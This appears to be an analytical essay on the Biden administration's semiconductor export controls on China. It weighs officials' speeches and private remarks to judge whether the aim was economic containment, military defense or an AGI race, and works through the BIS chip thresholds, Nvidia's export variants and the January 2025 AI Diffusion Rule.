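The White House never published its 2021 strategy paper, so people mostly use speeches to argue about how much of China's economy the administration meant to hold back. Before and just after the October 2022 rule, officials spoke fairly openly about slowing China or staying as far ahead of it as they could. Six months later, they denied wanting to stifle China's economy. Supporters of the containment account believe the earlier statements and treat the later ones as diplomacy. They are partly right, but the earlier statements support a narrower aim than many of these supporters suppose.

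### Raimondo, Sullivan and Blinken before the denials

In September 2021 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo talked about slowing China's rate of innovation. Most innovation has nothing to do with weapons, so this aim was wider than any BIS had given for its supercomputer listings. But Michigan Public's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Calls For The U.S. To Counter China's Economic Power* (2021) reports that she also complained that day that Beijing was stopping Chinese airlines from buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of American planes. New planes are good for China's economy, so someone who wanted to weaken that economy across the board would be unlikely to press Beijing to buy them. Her department also favored looser chip controls than the NSC did. The remark about innovation shows that a cabinet member could talk openly about slowing China a year before the rule, but Raimondo was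 not one of the people pushing hardest for the rule.

Jake Sullivan gave a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks after the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it needed licenses to sell its best chips to China. He spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the AI commission. Most of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022) concerns investment, talent and alliances, including $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. In the third of its four parts, on export controls, Sullivan said that staying only "a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the strategic environment. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

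Sullivan did not connect these chips to any particular weapon. He justified the lead by their "foundational nature", and earlier in the speech he had described computing as a source of both economic growth and military modernization. He then said that Western controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which showed that such controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could "impose costs on adversaries". He said this three weeks before the China rule, but the passage does not clearly show a plan to hurt China, because it described damage to the army of a country at war and did not name China. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from the time, called his remarks on protecting technology the most explicit statement so far of the administration's new policy on investment and export controls.

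Tarun Chhabra explained the new policy two weeks later in an online conversation with a Brookings Institution researcher. He said the government had to "extend absolute advantage" in certain critical technologies (Brookings Institution, *Global China*, transcript, 2022). The term is confusing, since any lead is relative to someone, but he seems to have meant that no particular lead would be large enough.

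Chhabra also said that, in choosing what to restrict, officials looked for technologies that China would need years to reproduce and wanted to avoid those that a company in a third country would sell instead. These criteria are weak evidence of motive, because anyone who wanted the controls to work would use them, whether the target was China's army or its economy. His answer about the letters to Nvidia is more useful. He listed concerns about modeling, large language models and weapons development two months before ChatGPT's release, which supports his later claim that language models had been a big focus when the controls took effect. He did not mention AGI, or slower Chinese growth as a goal.

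*New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that, the week after the rule came out, Sullivan called the policy a "small yard, high fence". The government would strictly protect only a few technologies, so that rivals could not use them to undermine American and allied security. Sullivan did not say how many technologies this would cover. A former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people", even inside the administration.

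Secretary of State Antony Blinken said at Stanford University on October 17, 2022, that the post-Cold War era was over and that countries were competing to shape what came next (*Secretary Antony J. Blinken on the Evolution and Importance of Technology, Diplomacy*, 2022). In a passage that The Wire China quotes, he put technology "at the heart of that competition". He was answering a question from Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, about the new National Security Strategy, so he was describing American foreign policy as a whole rather than explaining a chip rule. He thought China wanted a "profoundly illiberal" world order, but he also hoped to work with it on climate and health. Blinken evidently saw technology as a source of power in general and not just of better weapons, which fits the containment account a little better than a narrow defense account. But a country can also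 win such a competition by improving its own technology.

### What the containment account claims

Some Western commentators concluded within days of the rule that its purpose was to hold China back. Jon Bateman, a technology policy researcher, argued in Foreign Policy that Biden had gone "all-in on taking out China". He thought Washington's "restrictionists", who wanted to separate the two countries' technology industries, had won their debate with people who wanted limited restrictions on technology trade. Edward Luce, a columnist for the Financial Times, wrote that containing China was now Biden's explicit goal and described the rule as economic war. An AP report that Fortune (2022) carried in November was milder, but it also described a new phase in which trade mattered less than the contest to be the leading technological and military power.

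The containment account assumes that a country's power rests on its economy. By 2021 China had the world's second-largest economy, and many Americans expected it to become the largest. To keep growing, it had to move from assembling goods into more advanced industries, nearly all of which need good chips. Washington could therefore slow many of these industries at once by withholding the best chips and the machines for making them, while giving up only a small part of its own trade. On this view, officials cited national security because the law required it and because allies would not have joined an openly economic campaign. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI plan, has called the military explanation "a nice lie".

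The containment account explains several features of the October 2022 rule well. BIS applied the rule to commercial buyers as well as the military, and cut off American equipment for a chip production line that China already had running. Sullivan's new standard set no limit on how large a lead the United States should seek. The rule also followed years of action against Huawei, which had become a world leader in 5G equipment.

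Some writers use the word "containment" without making a claim about motive. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, use it as a label for the whole series of restrictions and study how Chinese developers responded. They assume the controls were meant to slow China's AI and do not ask why Washington wanted to slow it. A 2026 critique by the Internet Governance Project has a section headed "The Biden policy of containment", but it traces the AI Diffusion Rule to a belief that superintelligence was imminent and that computing power would decide who got it first. This is the AGI account, with "containment" used as the name of the method. The number of writers who call the policy containment is therefore weak evidence of how many think officials wanted to damage China's economy.

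The political scientist Michael Mastanduno drew a more useful distinction in *Economic Containment* (1992), his history of CoCom, the Western export control group. In what he calls a strategic embargo, governments withhold only goods that would contribute significantly to an enemy's military strength. In economic warfare, they restrict trade widely to weaken the enemy's whole economy, because they think its military power ultimately depends on that economy. The United States pursued economic warfare against the Soviet bloc in the early 1950s. Its European allies wanted to trade with the bloc, and in 1954 they got CoCom to shorten its lists of restricted goods, which brought the group closer to a strategic embargo.

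Governments use both strategic embargoes and economic warfare to protect national security, so an official who says that a control is about security has not denied economic warfare. Telling the two apart requires knowing how officials decide what to withhold. Under a strategic embargo, they would ban a sonar component that hardly affects the economy and allow farm machinery that does, whereas under economic warfare they would worry more about the farm machinery.

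### Yellen and Sullivan deny it

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen replied to this kind of criticism in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on April 20, 2023 (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). She said that Washington had not designed its national security measures to win a competitive advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She acknowledged that the measures "may have economic impacts" but said that security concerns were the only motive, and that the government would hold to them even at some cost to the American economy. She argued that a growing China could be good for the United States if it followed international rules. The two countries had traded more than $700 billion in goods and services in 2021, and she thought a full separation would be "disastrous for both countries".

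Sullivan followed a week later with *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He spent most of the speech on industrial policy. Like Yellen, he said the chip restrictions were narrow and based on security concerns, and he denied that they amounted to a technology blockade.

The timing gives a reason to discount both speeches, because the administration was trying to manage tensions with Beijing and would have offered reassurance whether or not it was accurate. In February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and Beijing suspended most official contact. White House staff then spent months arranging a quiet meeting between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It took place in Vienna on May 10 and 11, three weeks after Yellen spoke. Sullivan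 later told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan for the second half of Biden's term was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid a conflict.

But officials were already making this denial before the Vienna meeting. Lincoln Daily News' *Commerce secretary to tout U.S. strategy to counter China* reported that Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", though it would not let China have cutting-edge technology for its military. She said this within two months of the rule and before the balloon incident, but she already had Japanese and Dutch officials to persuade.

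Yellen's own opposition to strict controls also affects how much weight her denial deserves. She probably meant what she said about her own aims, but her denial is weaker evidence of the aims of the NSC staff who designed the policy and won the argument against her.

The economic historian Adam Tooze disputed the word "targeted". In a reply quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2023), he pointed out that the targeted measures had included efforts to hobble Huawei, sanctions on the chip industry's entire supply, and the addition of most major Chinese research universities to the Entity List. Tooze is right that a ban on equipment for a whole class of factories is not narrow in the ordinary sense. But everything on his list concerns advanced technology or research, so it shows that the United States was trying to hold back Chinese technology in several fields, which is much less than trying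 to hold back the economy.

### "Go for the jugular" and "use a scalpel"

Private remarks should be better evidence than speeches, because officials have less reason to shape them for Beijing. Two of Biden's private remarks have become public, and they seem to conflict. Four people told The Wire China that he had told staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, but he also told them to "be surgical" and "use a scalpel" on the chip controls.

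The "scalpel" instruction is the more direct evidence of what Biden wanted from the chip controls, because it referred to them in particular, while "jugular" referred to the whole competition, including subsidies, tariffs and investment rules as well as export controls. On that reading, he was aggressive in general but cautious with the chip controls.

A supporter of the containment account can answer that narrow controls can still do serious damage, and that Biden may have wanted to restrict only a few goods that were vital to China. This reply has some force, because Chhabra's team did look for the few products that China could least easily replace. A short list of banned goods is evidence that officials were selective, but not that they wanted to do little damage.

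Both remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, since they are recollections from 2025, three years or more after the event. The four people may all have been remembering the same meeting, or one another's retelling of it. "Go for the jugular" would be more credible if it were an embarrassing admission, but former Biden officials were by then criticizing President Trump for trading the controls away, and a story that made Biden sound tough on China did them no harm. Even taken at face value, the phrase suggests that Biden wanted to win decisively but doesn't show whether he wanted China to be poorer or just to be behind.

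In December 2024 Raimondo said that holding China back is "a fool's errand." Critics of the containment account can cite this as proof that a central figure in the policy never believed in containment, but she was calling the aim futile, not denying that anyone had it. Her remark suggests that someone did. That same month BIS tightened the controls again, and Raimondo told a defense conference that she had to make "damn sure" China couldn't buy the restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe.

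The two positions are compatible if she thought controls could buy time but not decide the outcome. Alan Estevez, whom she chose to run BIS, similarly described the job to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as "impediment over here and run faster over there". An official with that view wants to slow China down to help the United States compete, not as an end in itself.

Carnegie's interviews also cast doubt on the most ambitious version of the containment account. Cold War containment was meant to put pressure on the Soviet Union until its system changed or collapsed. The study found that Biden's officials regarded China and its ruling party as permanent, and thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic damage. They said their goal was to coexist with China while keeping the United States ahead. The researchers were willing to disagree with officials, concluding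 that Biden's network of Asian alliances was in one sense a containment strategy even though a former senior White House official insisted it was not.

### Whether the largest possible lead amounts to containment

A lead is the difference between two levels. If A is the American level in some technology and C is the Chinese level, the lead is

A − C

Research spending can increase the American lead by raising American capability. An export control works by lowering Chinese capability or keeping it from rising, though it may also lower American capability a little by reducing American companies' sales. Under the two-generations-behind policy, officials had no reason to push Chinese capability down further once the gap reached two generations. They removed that limit when they decided to make the gap as large as possible. Sullivan was talking about export controls when he announced the change,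 so for advanced chips he was in effect saying that the United States would slow China as much as it could without unacceptable drawbacks. That policy is containment of a technology, even if officials prefer another name for it.

Containing a country's technology usually does little to contain its economy. If Washington kept China from building the quietest submarines, the Chinese economy would barely be affected. AI and advanced chips are harder to separate from the rest of the economy because they may be general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions that spread through most industries and keep improving. Electricity was one, and a country that fell behind in it in 1900 also fell behind in manufacturing.

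How much a US lead in AI would hold back China's economy depends on how much AI adds to growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would add half a percentage point a year to China's growth and that the chip controls take away a fifth of that. After ten years, China's economy would be about 1 percent smaller than without the controls, a substantial loss but a small one for a policy of economic warfare. If AI would add five percentage points a year and the controls again take away a fifth, the economy would be about 9 percent smaller, and very few trade measures could do that much damage.

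The containment and AGI accounts are less independent than they look. Someone who expected little from AI would have had no reason to think that banning AI chips would do much to China's economy. A more obvious way to hurt it would have been to restrict ordinary chips for cars, appliances and factory machines, which BIS mostly left unrestricted. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy and sought the largest possible lead in it would almost certainly have expected China to be much poorer as a result.

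Mastanduno's distinction can be applied to the 2022 policy by comparing it with what each strategy would require.

| | Strategic embargo | Economic warfare | US policy toward China from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods withheld | Those with significant military uses | Those that matter most to the economy | Advanced chips and the machines to make them, which matter for both |
| Civilian buyers | Can buy if the army will not get the goods | Cannot buy | Cannot buy the best chips |
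| Valuable goods with little military use | For sale | Withheld where possible | Mostly for sale |
| Investment | Restricted in military industries | Restricted widely | Restricted in chips, quantum technology and AI |

The policy looks most like economic warfare in its treatment of civilian buyers, but what it left unrestricted makes it look more like a strategic embargo. For example, in August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in three Chinese technology sectors. A former Treasury official told Carnegie that the limits were aimed at the engineering and scientific help that often comes with an American investor, and had little to do with denying China money, which it had plenty of. Chhabra had given the same reason at Brookings before the order, saying that the government did not want American investors to speed up the development of sensitive technologies.

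When the United States wanted to damage Russia's economy in 2022, it restricted a wide range of goods and imposed heavy financial sanctions within weeks, but it took no comparable measures against China.

A supporter of the containment account might reply that the US and Chinese economies depend on each other too much for Washington to treat China like Russia. Officials therefore concentrated on chips, where restrictions would do the most damage to China with the least harm to the United States. This may be true, but it makes the account very hard to test, because both broad and narrow restrictions would fit it. The measures that officials could have taken with little harm to the United States but chose not to take are better evidence than the number of goods they banned.

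### Telling an aim from a side effect

Yellen conceded that the controls might do economic harm but denied that the harm was their purpose. A government can expect a harm without aiming at it, just as a city that closes a bridge for repairs knows that nearby shops will lose customers but isn't trying to hurt them. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a way of telling the two apart. People who aim at a result look for ways to bring it about and try something else if it doesn't happen, while people who merely expect it do neither. The city, for example, would not close another road if the shops found new customers.

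A ban on chip sales leaves Chinese companies with less computing power, so their AI models are worse. The Chinese army then has worse AI, because it buys from those companies or builds on their models. Chinese businesses also have worse AI, so the economy grows more slowly.

Officials certainly meant to make Chinese AI models worse, even if they cared only about the military. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, Sullivan argues that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs go straight to its security forces. If that is true, the only way to hold back military AI is to hold back Chinese AI in general. Slowing the civilian industry is then a means to that end, so officials intended that too. Chhabra has spoken of accepting "some collateral impact" on commerce, but damage to a Chinese AI company is not collateral if the controls keep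 better models from the military by weakening that company's models.

Yellen's denial that the United States was trying to stifle China's technological modernization is hard to believe for AI and advanced chips, because the NSC staff had concluded that slowing it was urgent. Her denial that the government wanted to stifle China's economic modernization could still be true, because slower growth was a separate effect of the ban and not a means of weakening China's military.

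Bratman's test mostly supports her on that second point. BIS tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 in response to Chinese access to computing power. If it had aimed to slow China's economic growth, it should have been tracking that growth, but there is no sign that it tightened them because the economy was growing faster than it had hoped.

Officials also passed up chances to do more economic damage. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, limits what companies that take the money can build in China. Chhabra told the Brookings Institution that for older types of chips the limits apply to new production for export, so a subsidized company could still build a factory in China to supply Chinese customers. Congress and the administration were worried about American dependence on Chinese factories, and they did not try to deprive Chinese industry of the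 chips it uses most. But American companies wanted those sales, so lobbying could explain the exception just as well as restraint could.

The best evidence on the other side is Carnegie's summary of what Biden's officials believed in 2021. They thought that leading in new technologies early would help the United States keep its advantage in economic competitiveness as well as in military power. They therefore hoped for some economic benefit, which contradicts Yellen's claim that they were "motivated solely" by security and values. But a government can hope that American companies will stay ahead without wanting China to be poor.

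The effects of the controls are a poor guide to why Washington imposed them, because policies often have effects that nobody wanted. Jin and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American developers copied open-source projects related to language models to build on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The researchers can't prove that the controls caused the difference, but if the controls did, Washington helped build a Chinese open-source movement that it did not want.

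The cost to American companies is just as hard to interpret. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the market value of affected American firms by $158 billion, and that of the Chinese targets by $18 billion. These losses are evidence against the view that officials mainly wanted to enrich American business. They are weaker evidence about whether officials wanted to weaken China, since countries that wage economic warfare expect some losses of their own.

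The most useful missing evidence is whether officials' memos listed slower Chinese growth as a benefit or a cost of the policy. Yellen was wrong about the designers if they listed it as a benefit, and right if they listed it as a cost because it would anger Beijing or hurt American exporters. In former officials' accounts of the debate, the two sides argued about dependence, leverage and how soon China would catch up. Nobody is reported to have argued that a smaller Chinese economy would be good in itself, although people defending the policy years later would have little reason to mention that argument.

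Even if slower Chinese growth was only a side effect, officials could not have thought it a minor one. They restricted these chips because they expected AI to change a great deal, and they can't have expected it to transform warfare while leaving factories and offices unchanged. They accepted the risk of serious harm to China's economy for a military and technological lead. That is different from seeking the harm, but a Chinese official trying to predict US policy had little reason to rely on the difference.

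## What the chip thresholds caught and what they left alone

Export rules have to specify exactly which chips need a license, so they can show officials' aims more clearly than speeches do. The thresholds officials chose in 2022 and 2023 fit a policy of limiting China's ability to train large AI models much better than one aimed at its whole economy. They are weaker evidence of whether officials feared AGI or just a Chinese army with good AI, since both fears lead to nearly the same thresholds.

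### Processing power and connection speed in 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and leaving out memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 for processing power:

processing power = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

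Bits measure the length of the numbers a chip works with, and longer numbers are more precise. A chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If it can work at several lengths, its highest score counts.

Nvidia rates its A100, a data center chip from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 was 4 percent above the first threshold and exactly at the second, so officials probably set both to catch it.

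Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. Nvidia reduced only the connection speed, to 400 gigabytes per second according to CSIS, and kept all of the A100's processing power. The slower connections made the chip legal to export. Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, and the Chinese version, the H800, still scored about 15,800 for processing power, more than three times the A100's score. The 2022 rule set no limit on processing power for chips with slow enough connections.

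The second condition, on connection speed, fits poorly with the containment account. Slow connections mainly hurt the training of large models, because thousands of chips have to wait for one another's results. A hospital or a car company that needs a few chips would hardly notice the difference between an A800 and an A100. Officials who wanted to hold back Chinese business in general would have had little reason to let it buy the A800. Biden's instruction to keep the controls narrow might explain why officials were lenient, but not why they used connection speed to decide which chips to allow.

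A supercomputer that simulates warheads also needs fast connections, so a defense planner would care about them too. The formula for processing power better separates AI from weapons modeling. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that scientific computing needs high precision, whereas 16-bit arithmetic speeds up AI work. At 64 bits, the usual length for scientific simulation, the A100 manages at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 1,248. It crossed the 4,800 line only because of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

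BIS dealt with weapons modeling in a separate part of the rule, which covered supercomputers capable of at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits. That part fits the older defense concern well. The chip test fits a defense explanation only if the concern included military uses of AI.

In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) offered China's work on advanced AI as a clear illustration of the concerns behind the rule. Asked in the same briefing which kinds of AI BIS had considered, Kendler told companies that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". That answer seems to be evidence that the rule was not aimed at AI, but a seller can look up a chip's speed far more easily than it can apply a definition of AI.

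### Total processing performance and density in 2023

Connection speed turned out to be a poor thing to regulate. According to CSIS, a manufacturer could understate it, or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could change afterwards. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed and adopted two other measures:

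total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a chip's score is usually the same as under the 2022 formula. BIS then divided data center chips into two groups.

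| What the seller must do | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Get a license | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Get a license | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify BIS first | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Notify BIS first | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

For the second group, BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object to a sale to China, and sellers could not use this route for military buyers. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers if they scored below 4,800. Sellers could export the faster ones after giving notice.

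The next table applies both tests to four Nvidia chips, using speeds and chip areas from Nvidia's specifications and from technical reports. The RTX 4090 is a card for video games.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | Free to sell | License |
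| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 = 5,285 | about 64 | 609 | 8.7 | Free to sell | Notice |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, falls just below both limits in the second group. It scores 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its density is 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it without even notifying BIS, until BIS required a license in 2025. Nvidia built the H20 from the same large silicon die as the H100, with much of the computing capacity disabled. BIS counts the whole area of the die when calculating density, so disabling circuits lowers a chip's density as well as its score.

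Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the White House team would use density if it could redo the 2022 rule, so at least one official regarded the 2022 test as a technical mistake. The A800's year of legal sales is therefore poor evidence that officials were content for China to have such chips.

### Why density matters when buyers can combine chips

Suppose a company splits the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would score 1,664 and measure about 275 square millimeters. With only a line at 4,800, BIS would miss all three, although together they can do as much arithmetic as one A100. But splitting a chip does not change its density:

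4,992 ÷ 826 = 1,664 ÷ 275 ≈ 6.0

The 2023 rule therefore catches each piece. Splitting the chip into four would avoid the rule, because each piece would score 1,248, below the lowest threshold of 1,600. But the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which takes more money and electricity and makes the cluster harder to run efficiently.

The density thresholds also set a practical ceiling on scores. A data center chip that scores 2,400 or more avoids both groups only if its density is below 1.6, so its area must exceed 1,500 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 1.6). Standard chipmaking machines can't print a single chip much larger than 850 square millimeters. A chip made from one piece of silicon therefore had to score below 2,400 to avoid both groups, and the H20 reached 99 percent of that limit.

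The rule raised the price of computing power in China without limiting how much China could buy. A buyer needs about seven H20s to match the raw processing power of one H100, and the thresholds didn't stop it from ordering seven times as many. Khan later told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of a weakened version of a newer and much stronger chip would be "tantamount to canceling" the policy. The same reasoning applies to the H20, though less strongly. Former Biden officials insist that they would eventually have banned the H20. They are speaking in hindsight, but the claim is consistent with their record on the A800.

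The concern with combined chips suggests that the rule was aimed at large-scale AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that some chips below the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It feared that China would use them to train "frontier AI models" for unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyberattacks. Someone who expected AGI would have written much the same technical rule, but the examples BIS gave were all military.

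BIS also wrote the thresholds as fixed numbers. Under the old two-generations-behind policy, the limit would have risen as American chips improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes about 11 times as fast in five years, while the best one China can freely buy gets no faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before BIS loosened its policy in 2026. The growing gap fits Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, so it supports the AGI and containment accounts about equally.

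### Commerce loses the argument over the A800

The Biden administration argued privately for months over where to set the 2023 threshold, according to four former officials who spoke to The Wire China. One person said the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three agencies and the White House overruled it. Raimondo did support extending the controls to more countries and some of the other tightening.

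After losing that argument, Raimondo publicly criticized Nvidia for designing chips around the rules. According to CSIS, she warned that if the company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". That remark alone makes Raimondo look like one of the strictest officials. Nvidia did redesign around the line, with the H20, and BIS did not restrict that chip for the rest of Biden's term.

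The dispute fits the bureaucratic account in one respect, because Commerce favored looser limits, as it had before the 2022 rule. But the final rule was not an even compromise between the agencies. Commerce wanted to allow a score of about 5,000, and the rule effectively capped freely sold data center chips at less than half of that. The White House and the stricter agencies evidently cared more about China's computing power than about Nvidia's sales, which fits the AGI, defense and containment accounts alike. The only source for Commerce's proposal is one unnamed person.

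### What stayed open

The accounts differ more over what BIS should have left alone than over what it should have banned.

| What BIS left open | Account that predicts it best | Account that struggles most |
|---|---|---|
| Older-generation chips | AGI: they are a poor way to train large models | Containment: most Chinese industry runs on them |
| Most consumer electronics, including most gaming cards | AGI: they are hard to link into large clusters | Defense: small commercial chips can go into weapons |
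| Routers and other telecommunications equipment | AGI: they do not train models | Containment: telecommunications is a leading Chinese industry |
| Renting US chips through the cloud, until November 2026 | Bureaucratic: export law was written for goods | AGI: a renter can train the same model as an owner |
| High-bandwidth memory, until December 2024 | Bureaucratic: officials measured processors and neglected memory | AGI: fast memory matters greatly for large models |

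Most of these exemptions can still fit the containment account if the sales kept China dependent and paid for American research. The exemption for gaming cards is harder to explain that way. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the 2023 rule spared certain high-end gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4080 scores about 3,100, with a density of about 8, and BIS let Nvidia sell it freely. A data center chip with the same numbers needed a license, although data center chips were becoming Nvidia's larger business. If BIS had chosen exemptions to protect American revenue, it would more likely have exempted data center chips and restricted gaming cards.

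A commenter pointed out to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. This is evidence against the simplest defense explanation for the controls. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips but said that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers do. A defense official could also reply that there is little point in banning what China already makes. BIS said it had aimed its controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and could not produce.

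The exemption for cloud rental fits the AGI account worst. BIS had advised companies in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not in itself an export, so it could not close the gap just by lowering a chip threshold. In 2023 it acknowledged that renting could undermine the controls and asked cloud companies how they might recognize a customer training a large model, suggesting the model's size, training data or computing power as possible signs. Officials therefore knew about the gap and saw it in terms of AI training, but no general restriction took effect for another three years. McGuire's argument that Washington could cut off a cloud customer at any time may partly explain the delay, but it still seems too long for people who thought they were in a race that would decide the future.

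In the same document, BIS asked whether companies could build chips that work together in groups of up to, say, 256 but can exchange almost no data with anything outside the group. It would then exempt those chips from the controls. Chinese customers could use them to train small and medium-sized models, but not the largest ones. The proposal makes most sense if BIS was worried about large AI models in particular. It would have been a strange idea for officials bent on holding back Chinese business, since most Chinese companies could do a great deal with 256 of the world's best chips. It would also have been generous to weapons laboratories, which could run smaller simulations on several such groups. But BIS was only requesting comments, which commits an agency to very little.

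The controls on chip factories are less favorable to the AGI account. According to Kendler, BIS restricted American equipment for Chinese factories making any of three products:

- processors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below
- flash memory with 128 or more layers

AI chips need advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM. Flash memory mostly stores files in phones, laptops and data centers, so a limit on it would do little to slow AI training. When companies asked why BIS chose these three types of chip, Kendler said they had the most national security applications, but the examples that followed were all about processors.

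The containment account predicts the flash limit best. The Chinese company Yangtze Memory was already making 128-layer flash and had nearly caught up with its foreign competitors. BIS justified the limit in the rule by writing that advanced memory has missile and nuclear applications, but the same could be said of many products it did not restrict.

### Mistakes, lobbying and enforcement

Some odd features of the thresholds were mistakes, so one strange clause proves little about motive. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that its first rule had unintentionally restricted some computer technology for nearly every country. In April 2024 it corrected "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rules, and in February 2025 it corrected a license requirement for advanced chips that it had added a month earlier (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025).

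Industry also helped write the definitions. BIS worked closely with a committee of technical advisors on the 2023 formula, after companies complained that nobody could tell what counted as an "operation". Nvidia could have had more influence over the numbers themselves. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by arguing over where to draw it.

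BIS also needed measures it could check. It takes a chip's speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. For factories that make chips designed by other companies, it added a simpler warning sign, a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A factory can see those features without knowing how the finished chip will perform. The distinction between data center and gaming chips is weaker because it depends on how a company designs and markets a product rather than how a buyer uses it.

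The most reliable evidence comes from choices that BIS kept after hearing companies' comments and having a year to reconsider. These include the exemption for slower gaming chips and the decision to leave older chips alone. The connection-speed test is weaker evidence because BIS dropped it at the first revision. High-bandwidth memory falls in between. Officials restricted it only in December 2024, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the group should have moved sooner, which suggests that they had underestimated it.

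### The diffusion framework of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could keep buying almost freely, and China remained cut off. Most other countries received a limit, including friendly ones such as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. BIS set it at a total processing performance of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out at

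790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

xAI had already put about 100,000 H100s into one data center in Memphis, more than the basic limit would have let a whole country buy in three years. But BIS let a company that met strict security standards buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years, and it did not count small orders toward the limit.

Fear of smuggling explains part of this. The Wire China reports that officials worried that China would get chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the rule, recalled a bipartisan consensus that diversion to China was the biggest risk. Stopping diversion is consistent with any of the explanations, since a ban fails, whatever its purpose, if China can buy the chips through another country.

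But smuggling does not explain the rule's whole design. A limit based on the risk of smuggling would presumably have been much higher for Switzerland than for the Emirates, but BIS gave them the same one. BIS also required the largest American cloud companies, in return for general permission to build abroad, to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of the capped countries. Those terms concern where the world's largest AI clusters would be. The AGI account predicts that officials would care about this, but they might also have simply wanted to keep a valuable industry at home. The defense account does not easily explain the limit on Poland, a NATO ally that borders Ukraine, and the containment account does not easily explain any limit that does not affect China.

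BIS also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without paying for the training. The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few if any models had reached that level at the time. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable model.

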